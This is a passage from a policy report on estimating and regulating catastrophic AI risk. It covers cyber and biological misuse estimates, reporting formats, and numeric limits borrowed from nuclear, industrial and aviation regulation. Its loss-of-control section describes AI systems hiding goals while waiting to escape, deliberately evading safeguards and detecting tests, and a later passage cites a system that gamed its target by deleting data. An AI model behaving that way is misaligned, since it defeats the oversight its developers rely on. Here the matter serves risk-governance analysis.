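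The simulated attack has little influence on the total. It would still be $49.9 billion if a model never completed the attack, because most of the estimated harm comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes whose success rates are assumed. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate for attacks on corporate networks by multiplying the chances of the individual steps, most of them taken from the SaferAI study. This gave 8.4%, compared with 60% in the simulation. They acknowledge the discrepancy but do not resolve it. A developer that used 8.4% would lower its total to about $52 billion.

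The figure also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access through the company's servers and 2 for a model that anyone can download. They assumed these factors rather than measuring them. The table gives the added harm in billions of dollars a year.

| Access to the model | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
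|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public access | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public access with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted customers only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

Anterola and colleagues draw a firm conclusion only about public access, where the added harm exceeds $1 billion a year for every baseline in the range. They take the $1 billion figure from California's law, but note that the law applies it to one incident, whereas they add up the harm from a year of mostly small crimes.

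Anterola and colleagues' inputs can also produce the kind of number that a law on catastrophic risk might require. Only two of the ten types of attack, disruption of critical infrastructure and a strategic attack on a whole country, cause more than $1 billion of harm per success. Multiplying the assumed numbers of additional attempts at these by their success rates gives about 0.0026 additional incidents a year, or roughly a 0.26% yearly chance of one. But the success rates are guesses that the team kept above zero for transparency, since they barely affect the estimate of total losses. The same table implies about seven such incidents a year without AI, which a developer would need to check against the historical record. A model can therefore give a usable estimate of total losses but a poor estimate of the risk of a catastrophe.

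### Biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues found no figure they could defend for biological weapons. They could describe the stages of an attack, but they assigned no values to the number of attempts or casualties. Large modern attacks are so rare that analysts have almost no cases to count. Even fifty years without an attack of a given kind would show with 95% confidence only that the yearly rate had been below about 6%. That limit is 30 times the 0.2% in the invented filing, and it would describe a world without current AI.

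Test scores alone are not enough to produce an estimate. On one test of practical virology knowledge, a leading model scored about 52%, compared with about 22% for human experts, but the test covers only part of the process of an attack. AI has made most progress on stages that depend on information, while other stages require materials, equipment or practical skill. The effect of AI help also depends on how often attackers already complete a stage. If they succeed half the time, even perfect help with that stage can only double their overall chance of success, whereas raising a stage's success rate from 1% to 10% would multiply the overall chance by ten.

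Trials in which people plan or carry out tasks with AI come closer to measuring the whole process. In Anthropic's trials, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and the ratio rose to 1.97 for Opus 4.5. The company then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences could be due to chance. Anterola and colleagues conclude that experts would have to estimate AI's effect on each stage, especially the practical ones. They found no published study that had done this for the whole process, against an explicit baseline and with a method that several companies accept. A European consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem, and SaferAI leads its risk modelling.

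Forecasters can skip the stages and estimate the total directly. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong track records about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated a baseline risk of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The estimate was 0.4% if AI had that ability but models had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory. At 100,000 or more deaths per epidemic, the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

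These numbers cover a set period and a defined event, and the condition ties them to a test that a developer can run. A developer could start from them but would still have to work out how much of the additional 1.2 percentage points to attribute to its own model. The totals also don't show which stage of an attack the experts thought AI would make easier, so a reviewer would have little to check beyond the experts' written reasons.

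### Loss of control

A model of misuse starts with people who want to cause harm, and analysts can at least imagine counting them. When an AI system evades its developer's control, there is no obvious equivalent to count. Suppose a system carries out a million tasks a day. If each task had an independent one-in-a-million chance of leading to an escape attempt, the developer would see about one attempt a day and could soon estimate the rate. But suppose there is instead a 1% chance that the system has a hidden goal and is waiting for a good opportunity. The developer might see no attempts whether or not the goal exists, so it would learn very little from another million tasks without one.

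Copies of the same AI system share the same flaws, so a thousand copies could all fail in the same way at once, whereas a thousand criminal groups make different mistakes. A developer therefore can't multiply the copies' individual chances of failure as if they were independent. The same problem affects safeguards in which one copy monitors another.

Jackson and colleagues note that an AI system might purposefully evade safeguards, which makes it hard to fix the steps of a scenario in advance. Engineers listing the ways a reactor could fail don't have to account for a pipe that does this. Touzet and colleagues warn that laboratory tests are unlikely to make developers certain how a system will behave elsewhere, and the problem is worse if the system can tell that it is being tested.

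Experts could still give probabilities for loss of control, and a developer could combine them as for misuse. But the experts would have no past incidents and no test of the whole process to base their answers on. Anterola and colleagues don't attempt such an estimate even for automated AI research, which they think could make loss of control more likely. They consider it too unprecedented to model how it would cause harm. They propose measuring the speed of AI progress instead, with a threshold at five times the earlier trend, sustained for at least three months. They calculate that Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times the trend. A regulator could check that ratio using published test scores, but would need a separate argument to derive a probability of catastrophe from it.

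## What unit and format would make the figures comparable?

Two developers' honest risk estimates can mislead anyone who compares them if they cover different periods or activities. Suppose developer A reports a 1% chance of a catastrophe over the next five years from everything the company does, while developer B reports a 0.1% chance per year for each of the four models it has in use. B's reported figure is a tenth of A's. But at a constant rate, A's risk is about 0.2% a year, while B's four models together pose a risk of about 0.4% a year, twice as high.

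This conversion depends on assumptions that neither company has stated. If A expects its risk to double every year as its models improve, its 1% total means that its annual risk rises from about 0.03% in the first year to 0.5% in the fifth, and B's current risk is more than ten times A's. B's 0.4% assumes that its four models would contribute to different catastrophes. If the same attackers would succeed with any one of the four, B's total could be as low as 0.1%, half of A's average of 0.2% a year.

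### What each unit hides

Even with the same period and scope, the choice of unit can change which developer looks more dangerous. Suppose developer C's models create a 2% yearly chance of an attack that kills 100 people, and developer D's create a 2-in-a-million yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a million.

| Unit | Developer C | Developer D |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of an event with more than 50 deaths | 2% | 0.0002% |
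| Expected deaths a year | 2 | 2 |
| Yearly probability of more than 50, 10,000 and 500,000 deaths | 2%, 0%, 0% | 0.0002% at each level |
| Band of ten for more than 50 deaths | 1–10% | 0.0001–0.001% |

The simplest unit is the probability of an event above a stated size, which Jackson and colleagues give as an example of a figure that would help people make decisions. But it doesn't show how far an event might exceed the threshold. With the threshold at 50 deaths, C looks 10,000 times as dangerous as D, but at 1,000 deaths C's figure would be zero. The unit also leaves out everything below the threshold, so a year with a hundred attacks that killed 40 people each would count as having no catastrophe.

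Expected harm includes events of every size, but it doesn't show whether the total includes a rare catastrophe. C and D both have an expected 2 deaths a year, although D's models will almost certainly kill nobody this year and have a very small chance of killing a million people. Frequent small harms can also make up most of the total, as they do in Anterola and colleagues' estimate for cybercrime.

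Adding deaths to dollars also requires a price on life, and the definitions of catastrophe now in use imply very different prices. Dividing each definition's dollar limit by its number of deaths gives $10 million a death for xAI, $20 million for California and roughly $100 million for OpenAI. The choice of price can change which developer ranks as more harmful. Suppose one developer's expected harm is 10 deaths and $500 million a year, and another's is 40 deaths and $100 million. The first developer's total is higher at $10 million a death ($600 million against $500 million), but the second's is higher at $20 million ($900 million against $700 million). Anterola and colleagues call this conversion contestable and prefer to count biological harm in casualties. A form with separate fields for deaths and dollars could avoid the problem.

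A curve that gives the probability of exceeding each level of harm contains the most information. It shows the probability of passing any threshold, and the area under it equals expected harm. C's curve stays at 2% up to 100 deaths, so its expected harm is 0.02 × 100 = 2 deaths. D's stays at 0.0002% up to a million deaths, which also gives 0.000002 × 1,000,000 = 2. But the curves don't always produce a ranking. C's is higher up to 100 deaths and D's is higher from there to a million, so a regulator would have to decide which range matters more. The developer also has to make many more estimates, and the evidence is thinnest for the largest harms, which a curve without a range around it would hide. A practical compromise would be to ask for the probability and its range at three or four fixed levels, such as 50, 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million deaths.

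Bands that each span a factor of ten, such as 0.1–1% and 1–10%, reduce false precision. They put A's 0.2% and B's 0.4% in the same band, which is reasonable when neither company knows its risk to within a factor of two. However, they also put 0.11% and 0.9% in the same band, and 0.9% and 1.1% in different ones. Reporting a single band can still suggest too much certainty, since the invented filing's range of 0.02% to 2% extends over three. Bands do have a unit, whereas nobody could convert NVIDIA's score from 1 to 64, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, back into a probability.

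### A report card in bands

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that coarse bands suit unprecedented events better than exact probabilities. They have built a full reporting format around bands, using a spreadsheet that was still an early test version when they described it. Assessors go through a list of the system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and ways of acting on the world, as well as the parts of society it could affect. They write scenarios for each and choose a severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8. The spreadsheet then looks up a risk level from 0 to 9.

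The table shows these risk levels and the number of deaths at which each severity level begins. It leaves out likelihood level 0, which covers events that are impossible or rarer than 1 in a trillion.

| Likelihood (level) | 1 death | 20 | 700 | 40,000 | 3.5 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100% (8) | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–10% (7) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.1–1% (6) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
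| 0.01–0.1% (5) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 (4) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 (3) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million (2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Each likelihood level spans a factor of ten, but the severity levels are much wider and widen as they go up. Their boundaries are rounded products of successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55, and so on), which Wisakanto and colleagues chose to reflect how harm can cascade through society. Each severity level also has equivalents in money, lost jobs, environmental damage and other harms. At most levels, the money equivalent is about $10 million per death, so a cyberattack that costs $7 billion and kills nobody gets the same severity level as an attack that kills 700 people.

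The levels are so wide that the final score can hide large differences in risk. Over one year, risk level 4 covers anything from 0.01 to 350 expected deaths. The first section described two developers that both file 0.2%. The one whose figure includes a 0.01% chance of a pandemic has about 500 times the expected harm of the other. The other developer would get a 4 on the report card. The one with the pandemic risk would get a 4 or a 5, because 0.01% is exactly on the 1-in-10,000 boundary and its assessors could put the pandemic on either side. The likelihood levels also leave a gap between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so a developer whose risk was just below Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million would have no level to enter.

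The report card gives the highest risk level among the scenarios, not their total. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this so that minor scenarios would not dilute a serious one, as they would in an average. But a developer with one scenario at 0.5% a year would get the same score as one with twenty independent scenarios of the same severity at 0.5% each, whose combined probability is about 9.5%. A second output, which counts the scenarios in each cell of the table, would show the difference, but the count depends on how finely the assessors divided the risk. If they split a 2% scenario into four 0.5% scenarios, its likelihood level would drop from 7 to 6.

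The assessment process also affects the score. Team members first estimate separately and then discuss large differences, and if they still disagree, the team keeps the highest estimate. This guards against underestimation, but it makes a large team likely to report a higher level than a single assessor with the same evidence. More thorough assessments also tend to find more scenarios, which can raise the maximum. The card has a code showing how deep the assessment was and whether a team did it, so readers can at least avoid comparing a quick review with a deep one.

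Assessors also record the system's version, the access they had, the safeguards they assumed, and whether the assessment covers one build or a whole product line. They choose the period, and the form gives "1 year or 5 years" as examples. A constant risk of 0.3% a year is at likelihood level 6 over one year and level 7 over five, so assessors who choose different periods could reproduce the mismatch between A and B. Since each card describes a system or product line, a regulator would also need a rule for combining cards into a figure for the company.

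### What a standard form would have to fix

A regulator could avoid most of these mismatches by setting a rule for each entry in advance. The table lists suggested rules, each with an example of how two honest companies' figures could differ without it.

| Entry | Possible rule | Difference without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Event | More than 50 deaths from one incident, plus three higher levels | One company counts deaths, the other counts serious injuries too |
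| Causes | A common list of scenarios, plus an allowance for the rest | One models three scenarios, the other thirty |
| Period | The next 12 months, with a second figure for five years | One reports 0.2%, the other 1%, for the same risk |
| Scope | A company total and a line for each model | One reports a total, the other a figure per model |
| Internal use | A separate line for unreleased models | One leaves out a model that only its staff use |
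| Release conditions | A category for each model, such as free download or vetted customers | One assumes public access, the other vetted customers |
| Baseline | Absolute risk, and the increase over a fixed date | One compares with no AI, the other with its last model |
| Safeguards | One figure with them and one without | One assumes that its filters work, the other that they fail |
| Percentiles | 5th, 50th and 95th, and the mean | For the invented filing, one reports the median of 0.2%, the other the mean of 0.53% |
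| Shared events | The full risk, with a mark where other developers' models may contribute | One counts the whole event, the other a share |

The company should calculate the total risk from its models, because only it can judge how far those risks overlap. The release category can matter more than the model, since Anterola and colleagues' estimates for free download and for vetted customers differ by a factor of about 400.

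The list of causes affects fairness as well as accuracy. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods may produce only a lower bound, because analysts model a fraction of the possible scenarios and have no objective test for whether they have modeled enough. If two companies' models are equally dangerous, the company that models thirty scenarios will probably report a higher risk than the one that models three. Jackson and colleagues recommend research on how to tell whether an estimate is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound. A form could require that label, but it would also have to require the same kind of estimate from everyone, since comparing one company's lower bound with another's central estimate gives little indication of which company's risk is lower.

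Companies already use different baselines. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares it with a world without generative AI. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon and Meta, describes another common practice, comparing a new model with earlier ones to judge relative risk. This is easier, but as the first section explained, it can hide a steady rise in total risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises developers to use "appropriate base cases" to distinguish minimal from substantial increases in risk, but leaves the choice of base case open. A fixed date such as 2021 would stop the baseline from moving, though analysts would find that baseline harder to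 reconstruct each year.

Risks that involve several companies' models are the hardest to standardise. Suppose there is a 0.3% yearly chance of an attack in which the attackers use models from three companies. If each company counts the attack in full, their filings add up to 0.9%, three times the true figure. If each applies the but-for test, and so counts only attacks that would not have happened without its model, all three could file zero when any one of the models would have been enough. Dividing the risk equally gives 0.1% each and the right total, but a company can't do this alone because it doesn't know what the attackers asked the other models. It would be more practical for each company to file the full 0.3% and mark it as shared, so that the regulator could compare the filings and count the attack once. The regulator could not do this with an anonymised average, like the one that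 signatories of the EU's Code have discussed for their forecasts.

Companies could fill in the same form and still use different methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that results are hard to compare when groups use differently structured risk models for the same scenario. Bank supervisors face a similar problem and have asked several banks to assess the same hypothetical portfolio. An AI regulator could give every developer the same invented AI model and scenario. If one company answered 0.1% and another 1%, the regulator would know to expect differences of that size in their real filings.

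### Existing work on templates

The Frontier Model Forum's published work on common practice has concentrated on capabilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments* covers procedures for finding out whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes an emerging industry consensus on a core biological threshold, the point at which a model's capabilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum has also published preliminary reporting tiers for biological safety tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has outlined a draft standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and the Forum commented on it in September 2025.

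Common reporting of test results would help, but participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop complained that no standard template exists to make even benchmark scores comparable between organisations. A common list of scenarios is probably easiest to write for cyberattacks, where analysts can start from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control, so a regulator that wanted comparable figures for those risks would first have to commission one.

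## How low would the number have to be, and what would follow if it were not?

The numeric limits suggested for AI range from 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock, in the table by Wasil and colleagues, to Russell's 1 in 100 million a year for human extinction. Wasil and colleagues offered their limits as illustrations. Russell argues by comparison with nuclear power, and his limit is ten times as strict as the one he quotes for European plants. Neither figure comes from a study of how much risk people would accept.

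Two reports from early 2025 discuss limits at length without proposing a maximum probability. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. It argues that governments should decide how much AI risk is acceptable, as they do in those industries. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, uses letters in place of figures. In one example, a model speeds up AI research by y% and makes loss of control z% more likely.

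The Berkeley recommendations are more definite about margins of safety. For weapons-related capabilities, they suggest a limit halfway to the level of a human expert, especially for models that anyone can download. They also advise setting some limits as if the model had no safeguards, because users can often bypass them. A model with half an expert's ability does not necessarily pose half the risk. If the lower ability halves an attacker's chance of completing each of three steps, the chance of completing all three falls to an eighth of what it was.

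A numeric limit would also need a rule for uncertainty. The Berkeley researchers describe comparing the limit with either the mean or the upper end of the range. The invented filing has a mean of about 0.53% and a range that ends at 2%, so it would pass a 1% limit under the first rule and fail under the second. If a range overlaps the limit, the researchers recommend further tests with a larger sample. That would help if the uncertainty is about how much a model improves people's performance, but a larger trial can't show how many terrorists are planning an attack.

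### What other industries' figures count

In 1954, the US Congress told the nuclear regulator to ensure "adequate protection" of the public and left it to define the phrase. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how long it took to put numbers on that standard. An advisory committee drafted the first goals in 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident, and the NRC adopted its final policy in 1986.

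That policy has two numeric health goals, one for cancer and one for prompt death in an accident. Under the second, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living within a mile already face. At American accident rates of the 1980s, about 5 deaths per 10,000 people a year, the limit is about 5 in 10 million a year. The NRC judged that an added risk this low would give a plant's neighbours no special concern, but said that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant.

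Behrens and Özcan cite two other US figures as limits that operators must show they meet: 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core and 1 in a million for a large release of radioactivity. According to the NRC history, the figures had a weaker status. A 1983 trial policy made the core-melt figure a design objective but kept it out of licensing decisions, and the 1986 policy omitted it. The 1986 policy included the release figure only as a guideline for staff to examine, and said that the safety goals could not be the sole basis for a licensing decision. A later NRC paper confirms that the policy "was not a regulation". The goals mainly help the NRC judge whether its regulations are strict enough, so they are a poor precedent for a limit that automatically blocks a product.

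The UK's Health and Safety Executive has separate limits for risks to individuals and for large accidents. Its 2001 *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for a member of the public and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For a major industrial site, it treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

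This last figure is the closest match to the invented filing, whose estimate of a 0.2% chance per year of more than 50 deaths is ten times HSE's limit. But HSE's limit applies to a single site. If all of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites were exactly at the limit, the country could expect such an accident about every three and a half years. Five AI developers at the same limit could together be expected to cause one about every 1,000 years. A regulator that adopted this limit would have to decide whether to treat a developer with customers worldwide like one chemical works or like a whole industry.

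Aviation's 1 in a billion applies to one flight-hour and one kind of failure, so it is less strict than it sounds. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains its origin. Aircraft systems had been causing about 4 accidents per 10 million flight-hours, so the target for all systems together became fewer than 1 per 10 million. Dividing that among an assumed 100 possible failures gives 1 in a billion for each. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year and just meets the overall target has a 3 in 10,000 chance each year of a fatal accident caused by its systems.

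The US rule, *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines an "extremely improbable" failure in words, as one that nobody expects to occur during the total operating life of all aircraft of a type. An FAA advisory document, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers how to calculate probabilities per flight-hour. The analysis also considers outside events such as lightning and bird strikes but not sabotage, according to definitions published by Sassofia (2023), an aviation training company. Deliberate attacks are a large part of the risk from AI, so the aviation figure leaves out much of what an AI developer would have to count.

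| Figure | What it counts | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 in 10 million a year (NRC) | Prompt death of an average person living within a mile | One nuclear plant |
| 1 in 10,000 a year (NRC, 1983) | Large-scale core melt, whether or not anyone dies | One reactor |
| 1 in 1 million a year (NRC, 1986) | Large release of radioactivity | One reactor |
| 1 in 10,000 a year (HSE) | Death of a particular member of the public | One person |
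| 1 in 5,000 a year (HSE) | An accident that kills 50 or more people | One industrial site |
| 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour (FAA) | One kind of catastrophic system failure | One aircraft |

The limits on individual risk protect people who live near a hazard, but they are especially misleading for AI because they do little to limit a danger spread across the whole world. Suppose AI-assisted attacks killed 50 randomly chosen people somewhere in the world every week. With 8 billion people alive, each person's yearly risk would be about 1 in 3 million, which is within HSE's broadly acceptable range. That range would also allow a yearly extinction risk of almost 1 in a million, nearly 100 times Russell's limit, because each person's risk of dying in an extinction is the probability that it happens.

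### Why one probability is not enough

At a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, an event that kills 50 people accounts for 0.005 expected deaths a year, and one that kills a million accounts for 100. If that probability is a reasonable limit for the smaller event, applying it to the larger one allows 20,000 times as many expected deaths. A regulator could lower the limit as the death toll rises, so that expected deaths stay constant. The US Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines for dams do something similar, using lines that slope down to lower probabilities as the number of deaths rises.

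A regulator might go further and give large accidents extra weight. The NRC's advisory committee proposed this in 1980 to encourage operators to reduce the potential for catastrophe. Its draft used a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. If the coefficient is applied as an exponent, an accident with N deaths counts as N^1.2. The table shows how both approaches would tighten the limit, starting from 1 in 10,000 for 50 deaths.

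| Deaths in one event | Expected deaths a year at 1 in 10,000 | Yearly limit that keeps expected deaths at 0.005 | Yearly limit with extra weight for large events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 360,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 91 million |
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 1.4 billion |

By this measure, even Russell's limit is lenient. A 1 in 100 million yearly chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 expected deaths a year, 16,000 times the 0.005 in the table's first row. Yet nobody could use the expert judgements described earlier to show that an AI model's risk was below 1 in 100 million, let alone 1 in 1.4 billion. A regulator could set limits for events with 50 or 1,000 deaths and compare developers' estimates with those limits. For the largest events, it would probably have to rely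 on other evidence, such as capability tests or the proofs of safety that Touzet and colleagues want.

A limit also has to match the range of causes in the estimate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises stricter limits for estimates that cover fewer kinds of harm, because the harms left out use up part of the total. The NRC's advisory committee supported a similar principle in 1985, that no single issue or type of accident should account for more than about 10% of any numeric objective. Under that principle, a developer with an overall limit of 1 in 10,000 could allow no more than 1 in 100,000 for attacks with one kind of biological weapon.

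### When an estimate exceeds the limit

The strictest response is to refuse permission. Behrens and Özcan explain that Britain's nuclear regulator can withhold or revoke a licence, and that the plant must then stop operating until the operator has reduced the risk and the regulator has approved a new safety case. An AI regulator could do the same with a model that runs on the developer's computers. The regulator could not recall a model that people had already downloaded, so before release it would have to consider the risk in all later years.

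The regulator could instead require more safeguards. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, traces the British scheme to a 1992 document on nuclear power that divided risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable regions. In the tolerable region, an operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means weighing the cost of each further safeguard against its benefit.

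Suppose an AI regulator put the boundaries at 0.1% and 0.001% a year for incidents with more than 50 deaths. The invented filing, at 0.2%, would be in the unacceptable region. If new safeguards reduced the risk to 0.05%, the developer could release the model but would still have to consider a further measure that would reduce the risk to 0.01%. For incidents with about 100 deaths each, that measure would prevent 0.04 expected deaths a year, worth $400,000 at $10 million a life. For pandemics with a million deaths each, it would prevent 400 expected deaths a year, worth $4 billion. The regulator would therefore need to know how severe the incidents could be to decide which safeguards were reasonable.

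A lighter rule would require a developer above the limit to justify its decision to the regulator or to its own board. This suits a regulator that does not fully trust the limit, but it achieves little if the regulator or board will accept any explanation. A rule that only requires disclosure needs no limit, because customers, insurers and voters can judge the figure for themselves.

An AI regulator could start with a trial like the NRC's. For two years after 1983, the NRC kept its draft goals out of licensing and compared them with a few past regulatory decisions. The goals generally supported the same decisions, but this depended on how staff applied them and treated uncertainty. An AI regulator could collect estimates without enforcing a limit and check which past releases various limits would have stopped. If the answer changed whenever the regulator switched from the median to the mean,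 the limit would not be ready for use in decisions.

### A fixed limit or a balance of risks and benefits

Medicines regulators weigh each drug's risks against its benefits, and Denmark's agency can change its assessment as it learns about side effects in patients. The FRONTIER Act's balancing test would apply similar reasoning to AI. But unlike a patient, who can usually refuse a drug, someone who has never used an AI model cannot refuse the risk it creates.

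Under the NRC's policy, nuclear power's risk to society should also be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The advisory committee's 1980 draft estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. For nuclear power, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output and a goal of fewer than two. AI has no comparable unit of output. The alternative to releasing a new model is often to keep using the previous one, so a fair comparison would count only the benefits the new model adds.

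*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* rules out accepting intolerable risks whatever the benefit, but asks regulators for guidance on weighing benefits against risks below that level. This combination resembles the British scheme and seems the most defensible. The fixed limit protects people who gain little from the technology, and below it a very useful model can justify more risk than a trivial one. The balancing still needs scrutiny, since the NRC's advisory committee worried in 1986 that cost-benefit analysis would come to dominate safety decisions.

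### Who has the right to set the limit

Behrens and Özcan found that governments decide how much risk is acceptable in all four industries they studied, and that companies have to prove they meet the standard. AI companies do both themselves. The Berkeley report cites a survey in which 51–78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. The best argument for this is that a company profits from a release while other people bear much of the risk, and a government at least answers to some of those people.

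Governments have not always consulted widely about such limits. HSE received just over 150 responses to the draft of its 2001 document, many of them from organisations. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public: appraisal guidance* recommends explicit steps to find out what concerns the public and why, alongside the technical analysis. For AI, the people at risk also include citizens of other countries, who have no vote on a limit set by the US or the EU. Those in poorer countries may need a stricter limit, since their countries could find it much harder than rich ones to recover from the same damage. Behrens and Özcan would ideally like governments to agree internationally on acceptable levels of risk.

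### Does a limit give permission?

A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year appears to let a company impose any smaller risk on people who never agreed to it. One reply is that companies already impose some risk when they release models, without saying how much. Publishing the figure would at least let people object. HSE made a similar argument when it published its account of nuclear risks in 1988. It said the public ought to have an accurate account of important industrial risks. It also rejected the view that public discussion merely provokes objections to things that don't really bother people, because many people were bothered.

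But that is an argument for disclosure, and a limit has other effects. A company whose risk was 1 in a million might remove expensive safeguards, let the risk rise to nearly 1 in 10,000 and point out that it was still within the law. The British scheme guards against this by tolerating a risk in the middle region only if it is as low as reasonably practicable, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. A company that removed a cheap and effective safeguard would break that rule even if its estimate stayed below the upper limit. Lawmakers could add that meeting the limit is no defence against a negligence claim.

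Some people would still object that nobody has the right to impose even a tiny chance of human extinction. No numeric limit above zero would satisfy them. Behrens and Özcan point out that eliminating the risk would mean banning advanced AI and giving up its benefits.

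## Can such estimates be trusted?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known argument against numeric estimates of AI risk in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that governments should not base policy on anyone's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. They say such forecasts may still help companies and other private decision makers, but a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, so its forecaster must be able to convince a sceptic. They think only past frequencies, a reliable theory, or trust in the forecaster's judgement could do that, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

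### Precedents and theories

Most risk estimates extrapolate from a reference class, which is a set of similar past events. A car insurer can use accidents among drivers in the same city, and its estimate might vary by 20% depending on which records it picks. Political forecasters have less obvious reference classes. In 2015, they could compare a Greek exit from the eurozone with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For extinction by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

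Tokson (2024), a law professor at the University of Utah, argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a reply published by Lawfare, that the steps leading to human extinction by AI have precedents even if the whole sequence does not. He identifies three: someone develops AI that is more capable than humans in general, the AI turns out not to share human goals, and humanity dies out as a result. For the first, he points to games such as chess and Go, where machines already surpass people. For the second, he cites systems that met their targets in unwanted ways, including one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. For the third, he cites the species that humans and invasive animals have driven extinct. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the three.

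Splitting a catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities, as the risk models described earlier do, would make forecasters say which step they find unlikely. But the precedents are consistent with a wide range of estimates for each step. Suppose reasonable people could put the first step anywhere from 20% to 90%, the second from 5% to 50% and the third from 1% to 50%. The product could then be anything from 0.01% to 22.5%.

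A good theory can make up for missing precedents, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact must be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. The closest equivalent for AI is a set of forecasts that assume human-level AI will need about as many calculations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these forecasts much weaker than those behind the asteroid estimates, and the forecasts don't cover loss of control.

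Tokson also rejects the premise that a policy needs a well-founded probability. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise figures. When a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he favours "maximin", or choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. This is a reasonable argument for regulating AI under uncertainty, but it gives little support to requiring numeric estimates. A regulator following maximin would treat a 0.2% risk and a 20% risk the same way once both counted as nontrivial. The probability matters only for deciding whether a risk is nontrivial, and Tokson doesn't give a threshold for that.

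Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is also weaker when the duty is lighter. They worry about burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on releasing models for anyone to download. A law could restrict a company based on its estimate, for example by blocking a release if the estimated risk exceeds 1 in 10,000. If the law only requires the company to file the estimate and its reasoning, the only burden is preparing them, unless publication drives away customers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and a risk model does this much better than a survey.

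### From extinction to an attack that kills 50 people

California's threshold of more than 50 deaths from one incident is much closer to ordinary experience than extinction is. Bombings and industrial accidents have killed that many people many times, so analysts can count past cases. They also have some theory to draw on, since an attacker has to obtain a weapon before using it. And a forecast for the next 12 months can be checked against what happened, unlike a forecast of extinction, which nobody could score after the event.

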